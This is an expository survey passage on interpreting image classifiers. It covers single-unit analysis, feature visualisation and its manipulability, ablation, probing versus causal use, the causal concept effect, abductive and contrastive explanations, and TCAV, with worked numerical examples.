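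A single unit can detect a concept surprisingly well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A segmentation network outlined 1,825 concepts in the images. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the training data had no airplane label. The paper also tested the unit on ImageNet, classifying a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded a threshold. The balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%.

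So unit 150 does respond to airplanes, but it is much less certain that it responds only to airplanes. Suppose the error rate were the same for airplane pictures and other pictures, and the test set contained 50 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two of which are airplanes. About 86 of the 100 airplane pictures would then pass the threshold, along with about 7,200 of the other 49,900.

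### Pictures made for one unit

Instead of searching for pictures that activate a unit, one can make them. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and computes how the unit's activation $a_k$ would change with each pixel. It then moves the pixels a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

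Optimising a picture to activate a unit tends to produce patterns that look like noise unless further constraints are added. To avoid this, practitioners shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps and add terms that favour more natural-looking results. The method is attractive because a synthetic picture might isolate what the unit responds to. If the photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs on lawns, a visualisation full of fur would suggest that the lawns are incidental.

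Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They took Inception-V1, another early convolutional network, and chose a unit for the class "feather" and one that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures and acts as a switch. For a photograph, the switch pushes the donut signal below zero, so that ReLU removes it and only the feather signal passes. For a synthetic picture, it blocks the feather signal instead. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. When the researchers altered the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of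 a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could do this to mislead an auditor, although Geirhos and colleagues think that may rarely be plausible. Their test of an Inception-V1 that nobody had tampered with matters more for ordinary use. They visualised the class units in the last layer, ran the resulting pictures back through the network, and measured how closely the activations at each layer resembled those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The visualisations scored close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

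Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a synthetic picture can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. But the mismatch extended into layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. The test covers one network and one visualisation method, so other methods might do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution about visualisations. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and we know only which pictures produce the two extremes. If we guess 5 for every new picture, we will never be wrong by more than 5. They prove that no method using this information can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the standard way. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still help with many real units. The researchers recommend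 them for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### What else activates the unit?

Photographs that activate a unit most have a similar weakness, because they too show only one end of its range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people learn from such photographs. They selected 767 units from nine networks. In each trial, participants saw some reference pictures that activated a unit strongly and some that activated it weakly, and then decided which of two new photographs activated it more. The references were either photographs or visualisations. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

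When the new photographs came from the two extremes of the unit's range, people who had seen reference photographs were right about 80% of the time. Visualisations helped less in all the networks tested. For two networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by choosing new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with visualisations it came close to the 50% expected from guessing. A picture at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of pictures do, so participants' understanding barely extended beyond the most extreme cases. The units that people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder one.

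The study mainly tested whether larger networks have clearer units. There was some reason to expect this, because a network with more units can more easily give each feature its own. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million pictures instead of about one million. None of them had clearer units than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time, and the newest designs did slightly worse.

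The comparison between networks now looks unreliable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that people could pass the test by working out what a unit does *not* respond to. They repeated it for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. This time they replaced the strongly activating references with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had seemed clearer because its original score was 83%, against 80% for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50's original score is 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32's is 27 points above, which reverses the order.

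This makes the small differences in the 2023 ranking unreliable, but it doesn't show that scale helps. In their own experiment, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they thought a feature would be active in a new picture. A vision transformer trained on labelled pictures scored 86, where 50 is chance, and four foundation models of matching size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) scored between 71 and 80. The features were combinations of units found with sparse autoencoders, so the result isn't directly about single units. The team chose combinations because they consider single units too ambiguous for a fair comparison.

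Researchers call a unit "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) more strictly requires that the unit be highly active for two distinct concepts and that changing its activation affect the network's behaviour for both. Channel 361 clearly meets the first condition, since it responds to watermarks, whiskers and spider webs. Its relevance scores suggest that it also meets the second, but intervening on the channel would test this directly.

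Polysemantic units are a problem for *Network Dissection* because it keeps only the best label for each unit. In an earlier comparison, a unit that matched both "cat" and "car" would have counted under only one of them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes a score for how many meanings a unit has, calibrated against chance.

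*DUNE* (2026) tries to separate a unit's meanings. For each strong activation of the unit, it records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If whiskers and watermarks reach channel 361 through different earlier units, these records will form separate groups. *DUNE* then replaces the original unit with several subunits, one per group. Their activations always add up to the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change. Each subunit still needs a label, and that label needs the same checks as before.

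### Patches instead of objects

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, go further and deny that such units detect objects at all. An adversarial image is a photograph with a small amount of added noise, barely visible to people, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The researchers made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each version aimed at a different wrong class. For every neuron, they compared the 1% of ordinary photographs that activated it most with the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

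Dong and colleagues found that neuron 147 in a late layer of VGG-16 looked like a bird-head detector on ordinary photographs. But the adversarial images that activated it most showed all sorts of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. When an adversarial image did show a bird, the neuron stayed inactive. Across many neurons in three networks, the more specific a neuron seemed on ordinary photographs, the less the objects in its top adversarial images resembled those in the photographs, and the more the attack's target classes resembled the classes in the photographs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to "recurrent discriminative patches" associated with a class, not to objects or their parts.

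The experiment refutes the claim that neuron 147 responds only to bird heads, but the neuron evidently does respond to them in ordinary photographs. An attack that makes the network answer "bird" has to work through the late layers, so it will probably activate whichever neurons normally support that answer. Bau and colleagues (2020) interpret adversarial attacks this way, as attacks on the units that matter most for a class. On that interpretation, neuron 147's behaviour is evidence that the classifier's decision depends partly on it.

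Both readings depend on how the networks were trained. Dong and colleagues trained the networks further on adversarial images, penalizing them when the activations for an adversarial image differed from those for the original photograph. Afterwards, neurons responded to similar content in both kinds of image. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by between 1.4 and 3.9 percentage points, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

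### One concept, many units

A classifier may represent snow without having a unit that responds only to snow. Suppose a layer has two units, and snow activates the first, sand activates the second, and bed linen activates both. Later layers can distinguish the three as long as only one appears at a time, but neither unit responds to a single concept, and bed linen has no unit of its own.

Many researchers think real networks store features this way, which would let a layer hold more features than it has units. One basic weakness of methods that study single neurons, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), is the assumption that the number of units limits the number of features.

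*Network Dissection* replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random combinations of them. This is a rotation that the next layer can undo, so the network's answers need not change. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units are therefore much more meaningful than random directions, and people who study them aren't just imagining patterns. The experiment also shows that a network can make the same decisions with units that match far fewer concepts, so a classifier may rely on snow even if *Network Dissection* finds no unit for it.

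Starting with a concept and searching for its neuron doesn't avoid this problem. *Net2Vec* (2018) takes each of 682 concepts and looks for the single channel that outlines it best. Some channel will always score highest, even if the network spreads the concept over thirty channels and the top one carries only a little of it. And according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of such matching, only about a quarter of the concepts in the *Network Dissection* dataset match any unit, even in the network with the best results.

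### Units that the classifier depends on

The most thorough case for a single unit's meaning concerns curves. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular orientations. They examined photographs and visualisations of these units. They also rotated artificial curves and found that as one unit's response faded, a neighbouring unit in the same family responded more strongly. They then traced the weights that build a curve unit from earlier line detectors, and found that later units use it to detect shapes such as circles. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their explanation and got units that behaved much like the originals.

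This is strong evidence about what the units respond to and how the network computes those responses. But curves are unusually easy to study because a researcher can draw them at any angle and thickness, whereas nobody can vary a bird's head or a microaneurysm so exhaustively. Knowing that a network has curve detectors also doesn't explain why it classifies an image as a zebra.

Unit-removal experiments test more directly whether a classifier uses a unit. The researcher sets the unit's output to zero, changes nothing else, and measures the classifier's accuracy again. A 2018 paper by Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that units highly selective for one class were no more important to overall accuracy than other units.

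Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance to particular classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and by 15% for "bedroom". Even a loss of 23 percentage points in one class changes the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class. Chance probably contributes to this figure, since it uses the worst of 365 classes for each unit. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the classes that lost the most accuracy tended to fit what the unit responded to. For instance, removing a unit for waterfalls lowered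 accuracy by 50% for "waterfall" and also lowered it for "fountain" and "hot spring".

Bau and colleagues extended this in 2020 to groups of units in their VGG-16 scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class. For "ski resort", the top four were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effects of removal on new ones, so chance patterns in the test set could not influence the ranking. The ski-resort column gives the accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50%.

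| Units removed | Ski resort | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost abolished the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and left the other classes nearly untouched. Keeping only those 20 preserved most of that ability. Across all classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%. Units important for many classes tended to match their labels better than units important for one class or none.

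Vision transformers show signs of similar specialisation. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traced the most influential neurons through the layers of a ViT-B-16 and found that certain neurons in each layer recurred for pictures of the same class. The results show which neurons matter for which class, but don't attach concepts to those neurons.

Bau and colleagues conclude that their units divide scene classification into simpler problems, such as detecting snow and detecting trees. The removals show that the classifier depends on these units. This does not by itself show that it relies on snow, mountains, houses and trees, because setting a unit to zero removes all its responses, including any that its label leaves out. One could test the "house" unit by comparing pictures of ski resorts with and without visible houses. If the unit matters because of houses,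 removing it should reduce accuracy mainly on the pictures that show them. If accuracy falls just as much on the others, the classifier was using the unit for something else.

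## How does using a concept differ from merely containing it?

Comparing the classifier's labels for images of ski resorts with and without houses would test whether it uses houses. An easier and more common experiment tests only whether the network's activations contain information about houses. The two experiments can have different results, because a layer can contain a lot of information that never affects the label.

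### Encoded, decodable and used

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define three properties that are easy to confuse. Let $M$ be the state of a concept in a picture $O$ (stripes or no stripes, say), let $\phi(O)$ be the activations of one layer, and let $f(O)$ be the classifier's output. The layer encodes $M$ if its activations and $M$ are statistically dependent, so that knowing the activations changes the odds of stripes. $M$ is decodable if some readout from a chosen family, such as weighted sums, predicts $M$ from the activations with less than a chosen amount of error. The classifier uses $M$ if

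$$P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2))$$

for at least one pair of values $m_1$ and $m_2$. The notation $do(M = m)$ means that somebody sets the concept to $m$, instead of selecting pictures in which it already has that value.

A layer can encode a concept that a given kind of readout can't recover. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information about a zebra's stripes, but no weighted sum of pixel values reliably detects stripes, which can appear anywhere and at any angle. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the eye, where the retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it further before a linear readout could recover it. Su and Zhang's proof uses a simpler case. Suppose $M$ is equally likely to be positive or negative and a layer keeps only $M^2$. If the layer's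 value is 4, $M$ could be either 2 or −2. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is always 0, which is also the best guess for someone who can't see the layer.

Researchers usually test decodability with a linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* writes as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ stands for the layer's activations and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Training on labelled pictures adjusts $W$ and $b$ but leaves the network alone. High accuracy on new pictures shows that the concept is decodable. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the concept may be absent, the probe too simple or the sample too small. Su and Zhang met the last problem in their own audit of a benchmark about drones. Their best readout of the drones' radial velocity reached a correlation of only 0.08, but they calculated that their sample could reliably reveal only correlations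 of about 0.6 or more.

A concept can be decodable from a layer without the classifier using it. Suppose a layer holds two independent numbers, $M$ and $Z$, and the classifier's answer is the sign of $Z$. A readout that copies $M$ recovers it perfectly, but setting $M$ to any value doesn't change $Z$, so the answer stays the same.

The problem also occurs in real networks, though they are less tidy. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes a way to audit image networks for shortcuts, cites experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property from a network's activations often left its predictions unchanged. The paper concludes that treating probe accuracy as a measure of importance produces false positives.

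### Stripes and grass

In the proof, the unused concept is independent of everything the classifier uses, but concepts in photographs tend to occur together, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Suppose stripes ($S$) and grass ($G$) each appear in half of a set of pictures, and 90% of the pictures contain both or neither. A classifier's zebra score is $0.1 + 0.8G$, so it depends only on grass.

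| Picture shows | Share of pictures | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 45% | 0.9 |
| Stripes only | 5% | 0.1 |
| Grass only | 5% | 0.9 |
| Neither | 45% | 0.1 |

Adding or removing stripes while keeping the grass as it is doesn't change the classifier's score, whereas adding or removing grass changes it by 0.8. Yet the mean score is much higher for pictures with stripes, because nine in ten of them also have grass. Their mean is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.18 for pictures without stripes. This gap of 0.64 could be mistaken for strong evidence that the classifier relies on stripes.

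A probe does no better, because one that reads only the grass signal predicts stripes correctly in 90% of the pictures, even if the layer contains nothing about stripes apart from their correlation with grass. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, would count this as weak decodability, since the probe works on pictures like those it was trained on. Strong decodability requires the same probe to work without retraining when somebody changes the concept. If we remove the stripes from every picture that has them, add stripes to every picture that doesn't, and leave the grass alone, the grass-reading probe gives the same answers as before, so its accuracy drops from 90% to 10%.

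Passing this stricter test would still not show that the classifier uses the concept. A layer might hold separate signals for stripes and grass while the later layers use only the grass signal, as in Su and Zhang's proof.

### Information in one place, influence in another

Probes can also miss activations that do affect the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in synthetic pictures, until it made no mistakes. In each layer, the network has a list of activations, called a token, for every patch of the picture. An extra token, called the CLS token, gathers information from the whole picture for the final answer.

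Huang and Chang compared probes with activation patching, which copies a token's activations from one picture's run into another's and lets the network finish its computation. Suppose one picture shows a square and a rectangle, and a second shows only the same square. When they copied the square's token from the first run into the second in the middle layers, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1. Yet probes recovered the total count only poorly from the object tokens in these layers.

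In the final layers, probes could read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still writing new information into the CLS token, which would overwrite any patched value.

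The object tokens lack influence in the final layers partly by design, because the answer comes from the CLS token and they have few routes left to affect it. The result for the middle-layer CLS token is better evidence that decodable information can go unused. The weak decodability of the object tokens is less certain, since the probes were linear and had only about 750 training pictures. But those tokens did not carry an exact count. When the researchers copied the rectangle's token from a picture with three objects into a picture of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 and never reached 3.

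### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turn the definition of use into a measurement. For a concept $C$ that is either present or absent,

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

where $I$ is an image and $g$ is the process that produces images from concepts. In practice, one makes pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept and averages the differences in the score. In the example above, the effect is 0 for stripes and 0.8 for grass. If we leave out the word "do", the formula describes the gap between ordinary pictures with and without the concept, which was 0.64 for stripes.

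To find out how far the two quantities differ in trained networks, Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could change a concept exactly. In one, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. In another, they pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They also computed Kim and colleagues' score, which measures how often a shift towards the concept raises the logit.

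| Concept | Share of each class that shows it | Causal effect | Gap between ordinary pictures | Kim and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The first row follows from arithmetic. A classifier that recognises orientation perfectly and ignores colour will answer "horizontal" for 60% of red bars and 40% of green ones. This gives a gap of about 0.2, even though colour has no effect on the classifier's answers.

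Goyal and colleagues say that Kim's score overstates a concept's importance, but the score and the causal effect they compare it with aren't on the same scale. The more serious problem is that Kim's score could lead a reader to conclude that a network uses a concept it ignores. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, a network with enough training data still learned to ignore colour, so the causal effect of colour was zero, yet Kim's score was 1.0, the highest possible.

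The table also shows that a classifier may not use a correlation in its training data. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because a classifier confused these two classes most easily. With classes that were easier to tell apart, the classifiers tended to ignore the pasted object. *CEBaB* (2022) later made a similar comparison for text models, using pairs of texts that differed in one concept. Most of the explanation methods it tested, including Kim's, predicted the effect of the change no better than a simple baseline.

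An average effect can understate a classifier's use of a concept as well as overstate it. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "zebra" when it shows exactly one of stripes and grass, and half of all pictures show grass whether or not they show stripes. If we give every picture stripes, half of them will be labelled "zebra". If we remove all the stripes, the other half will be. The causal concept effect is zero, and the classifier doesn't use stripes even by Su and Zhang's definition, because the overall distribution of answers is the same. Yet changing the stripes changes the label of every picture. Averaging the size of each picture's change, regardless of direction, avoids this error.

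### Sensitive, necessary, sufficient

A concept with a nonzero effect may still not be able to change the label. Suppose a classifier answers "zebra" when its score is above 0.5, and a picture shows both stripes and a mane.

If a classifier's score starts at 0.1 and gains 0.45 for stripes and 0.45 for a mane, a picture with both scores 1.0. Removing either concept lowers the score to 0.55, and the picture keeps its label. The score is sensitive to both concepts, and either is sufficient for the label, but neither is necessary. If each concept adds only 0.3, the picture scores 0.7, and removing either concept lowers the score to 0.4, which changes the label. Both concepts are now necessary and neither is sufficient alone, although each affects the score less than before.

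An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that fixes the label as long as they stay unchanged, whatever happens to the rest. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose change can alter the label. A set is minimal if no concept can be dropped from it, so one picture may have several such sets of different sizes. With weights of 0.45, the abductive explanations are {stripes} and {mane}, and the only contrastive one is {stripes, mane}. With weights of 0.3, the only abductive explanation is {stripes, mane}, and the contrastive ones are {stripes} and {mane}. Every abductive explanation shares at least one concept with every contrastive one. Otherwise, changing the contrastive set could alter the label while the unchanged abductive set kept it fixed, which is a contradiction.

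In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compute such sets by erasing concepts from a network's activations. They get a direction for each concept by passing captions that mention it through CLIP's text encoder, and learn a linear map between CLIP's activations and those of the network under study. They test CLIP itself and two older kinds of network, ResNet18 and VGG19, on photographs of animals and vehicles and on satellite images, with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts.

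A single picture can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, so Canizales and colleagues looked for those that recur across a group of pictures, such as all correctly classified cars. In each of the four groups they examined most closely, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every picture under at least one of the erasure methods. Some explanations were sensible, such as "harbour" being sufficient for "ship" and "forest" for "deer". Others were strange, and the five most widespread explanations for CLIP's correct classifications of annual crops in satellite images included "fairy" alone and "coal" alone.

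One possible reason is that the method erases only what lies along the directions of the listed concepts and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. "Fairy" may therefore be sufficient only together with something in the remaining activations that the listed concepts don't cover. Another possible reason is that the direction for "fairy" picks up something else in satellite images.

The claim of sufficiency has another weakness. With 150 concepts, proving that one of them guarantees the label would require testing it with every combination of the other 149. Canizales and colleagues test only the case in which all the others are absent, and assume that restoring a concept never changes the label. They checked this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The label stayed the same in 99% of the checks for lakes that VGG19 had mistaken for pasture, but in only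 53% for rivers that ResNet18 had mistaken for crops. Many of their abductive explanations are therefore sufficient in the tested case but don't guarantee the label in general. Their contrastive explanations don't have this problem, because they prove that their search for the smallest sets gives the right result even when the assumption fails.

Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, obtain a real guarantee, but give up the names. Their "concept" is whatever a single neuron in the second-last layer captures, whether or not it means anything to a person. They keep these activations between 0 and 1 and follow them with a purely linear layer, which allows them to calculate the worst case. For a set $S$ of neurons, the smallest possible lead of the predicted class over a rival class $k$ is

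$$\text{lead}_k(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_{ik} + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, w_{ik}) + d_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ik}$ is the neuron's weight for the predicted class minus its weight for rival $k$, and $d_k$ is the difference between the two classes' constant terms. If the lead is positive for every rival, the neurons in $S$ guarantee the label.

Suppose three neurons have weight differences of 2, 1 and −1, activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and equal constant terms. Fixing only the first neuron leaves a lead of at least 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so that neuron is sufficient. Fixing the second and third leaves a lead of at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, though neither would be enough alone. Both sets are valid explanations. The OPTIMUS program starts with all neurons and drops them one at a time while the lead stays positive, so the set it returns depends on the order in which it drops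 them.

On a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, the sets contained on average between 354 and 434 of the 512 neurons, depending on the rule for choosing which neuron to drop next, so the explanations are long. The sets are probably larger because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of activations between 0 and 1, including many that no photograph would produce. Hoarau and colleagues present each set as a heat map, so the viewer has to work out which property of the highlighted region mattered.

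### When the concept is hard to change

All of these definitions assume that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for mutually exclusive concepts. For example, adding stripes to a plain coat means it is no longer plain. They suggest treating such concepts as values of one variable and comparing two values at a time, such as a striped coat with a spotted one. Grass needs the same treatment because something else has to cover the ground in its place, and sand may have a different effect from snow.

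Other concepts overlap. Removing grass usually removes green as well, so a drop in the score doesn't show which of them mattered. Testing the classifier on brown grass or a green floor would separate the two. The definition still applies when concepts are only correlated, however strongly. Even if every picture had both stripes and grass or neither, we could still edit one without the other, though we would have no ordinary photographs to compare with the result.

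Edited pictures may look unlike any the classifier was trained on, so its output may change because of the editing rather than the concept. The causal concept effect always depends on the process $g$ that makes the pictures. Goyal and colleagues pasted the same object at the same size and place in every room, so they measured the effect of that object in that place. For pictures from a generative model, they propose two checks: changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing an irrelevant dummy concept should have almost none. For coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the dummy concept had an effect of 0.003. An estimate that fails either check would be discredited, but passing both doesn't prove it right.

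Changing activations avoids the need to edit pictures, but the direction we change may be wrongly labeled "stripes". In the stripes-and-grass example, the stripes probe detects the grass signal. If we shift the activations until the probe no longer detects stripes, we remove the grass signal, and the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. We would conclude that stripes have an effect of 0.8, when their effect is zero. Testing the probe first on pictures in which only the stripes have changed would reveal the mistake.

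Even a correctly labeled probe direction may be the wrong direction in which to shift the classifier's activations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) argues that each concept needs two directions, one for detecting where it is present and another for varying it to see how the prediction changes.

Erasure can also have side effects. One method that Canizales and colleagues tested rebuilds the activations from a few concept directions before erasing a concept. For VGG19, the rebuilding alone often changed the predicted label, so they left the method out for that network.

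When researchers remove a component, later parts of the network may also compensate for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which they did so partly, to a degree that varied with the input. An unchanged label after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the network wasn't using the component. The paper compares this with work on zebra finches, where briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

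## How can a concept chosen in advance by an expert be tested?

Kim and colleagues used Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to get the concept scores they reported for retinopathy, aprons and captioned photographs. An expert can use TCAV to test any concept that pictures can illustrate, because the network doesn't have to be retrained and the concept doesn't have to be one of its labels.

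### From example pictures to a score

To test whether a classifier's zebra score is sensitive to stripes, an analyst goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures that show stripes, and a second set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer $l$. In a convolutional layer, each channel at each grid position counts as a separate number.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the direction perpendicular to it (its normal), pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C$. Scale it to length 1.
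4. For each zebra picture $x$, compute how fast the zebra logit would change if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.
5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the logit would rise. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures to see whether the score is stable.

Step 4 uses the gradient of the logit, the list of rates at which it would change with each activation. Multiplying it by the CAV gives the directional derivative $S$, and the score is the fraction of the class's pictures $X_k$ with a positive $S$:

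$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose the layer has two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 |

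Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 3/4. The score doesn't depend on their size. If picture C's gradient were ten times larger, its derivative would be −2 and the average derivative over the four pictures would be about −0.2, but the score would still be 3/4. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size.

If the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, as it often is near the end of a network, the gradient is the same for every picture. The derivative in the concept's direction is then also the same for every picture, so the score has to be 0 or 1.

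Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. For zebras, this test ruled out a high score for "dotted" in one layer of GoogLeNet.

With 500 runs, even a slight tendency will pass the test. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5. The runs also share the same pictures of stripes, so the test doesn't show whether pictures chosen by someone else would have given a different result.

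Researchers can also sort new pictures by their similarity to a CAV to check what it has captured. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The association is sensible, but it shows that the vector for an abstract concept can encode a good deal about clothing.

### The retinopathy study

In the retinopathy study described earlier, Kim and colleagues tested signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. At grade 4, the relevant signs scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, which agrees with medical practice. HMA, a separate aneurysm sign, also scored high at grade 1, which was misleading because HMA is more common at grade 2.

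Kim and colleagues linked the HMA score to the network's frequent confusion of grade 1 with grade 2, so the doctor wanted HMA to have less weight at grade 1. However, the score doesn't explain the error, because it shows that moving towards HMA tends to raise the grade 1 logit, which by itself makes "grade 1" a more likely answer. HMA could explain the error if it raised the grade 2 logit even more, but TCAV scores don't measure the size of either effect. Taken literally, the doctor's correction would lower the grade 1 logit for pictures with HMA and could push more of them into grade 2. She may still be right that HMA is involved, but testing this would require comparing its effect on both logits.

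The study also compared the signs with one another using relative CAVs. In a relative CAV, the second set of pictures shows the other signs being compared, so the vector captures what distinguishes one sign from the rest. This is useful for closely related signs, but the scores are no longer independent. With only two signs, swapping the sets reverses the vector, so a score of 0.9 for one implies 0.1 for the other, even if both would score high against random pictures.

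### Taking the list from an ontology

Medicine already had a list of signs for retinopathy, but a machine-learning engineer testing a plant classifier may not know which signs to include. In *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, Amara, Samuel and König-Ries take the signs from an ontology, a machine-readable description of a field's terms and their relations.

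Amara and colleagues' ontology covers nine tomato diseases and links each one to colours, leaf shapes and symptoms. Bacterial spot, for example, is linked to bacterial spots on the leaf, an abnormal leaf shape, and black, yellow, dark brown or light green discoloration. They adapted the structure from an ontology of rice diseases and took the symptoms from a handbook and from the source of their photographs.

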